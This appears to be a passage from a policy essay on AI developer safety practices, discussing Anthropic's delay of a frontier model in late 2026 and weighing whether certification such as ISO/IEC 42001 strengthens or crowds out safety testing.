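On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

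So Anthropic could hold back a model without having promised to. But the old pledge covered training as well as release, and it set the conditions in advance. Amodei (2026) now writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but outsiders can't check whether the company holds that belief.

The delay also came six days after the Axios report, so public pressure may have contributed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported growing criticism from the AI safety community and a rise in Anthropic's shares on news of the delay. If investors reward caution, a developer has less need of a pledge or certificate to make caution financially viable. One rise in the share price is weak evidence that they do, since investors may have expected a longer delay or worse news.

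### Does certification help safety work or replace it?

The best argument for certification is that it makes a company put someone in charge of each risk, record its decisions and answer an outsider's questions. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks supports putting someone in charge, since the work required many departments to cooperate and a named officer with a clear mandate helped them do it. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to assign responsibilities, so it could have a similar effect.

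However, Anthropic's officer had a demanding and fairly specific goal. Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared when the next set of safeguards was too abstract and difficult to plan for. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own goals, so a developer could appoint a responsible manager and give her little to achieve. Record-keeping can fall short in a similar way, as it did at TVS, where the first records covered usage but not errors. Neither case shows whether an outsider's questions help, because TVS reported no audit and Anthropic largely judged its own compliance.

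Critics of certification can argue that it replaces safety work. A company has a limited number of people who understand its risks, and they may spend their time on whatever the auditor will check. Karnofsky saw this danger in Anthropic's policy, where much of the compliance work falls on the employees who care most about safety, and people who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He also worried that Anthropic concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights and neglected many small, routine security improvements.

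Suppose Larkspur's testers have 3,000 hours a year and an audit takes 300 of them. The testers have 10% less time for testing, so the audit makes Larkspur safer only if it makes the remaining hours at least 11% more productive. It might, for example, reveal that nobody had tested messages in poor English. If Larkspur hires someone else to do the paperwork, the testers lose no time, but a small developer may not be able to afford that.

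The evidence for this criticism is also incomplete. Karnofsky describes one kind of security work displacing another, not paperwork displacing security. TVS measured usage instead of accuracy, but there is no sign that it had measured accuracy before. A funder could test the criticism by asking developers how many hours their staff spend on testing and how many of the problems they find get fixed, both before they apply for a certificate and a year after they get it.
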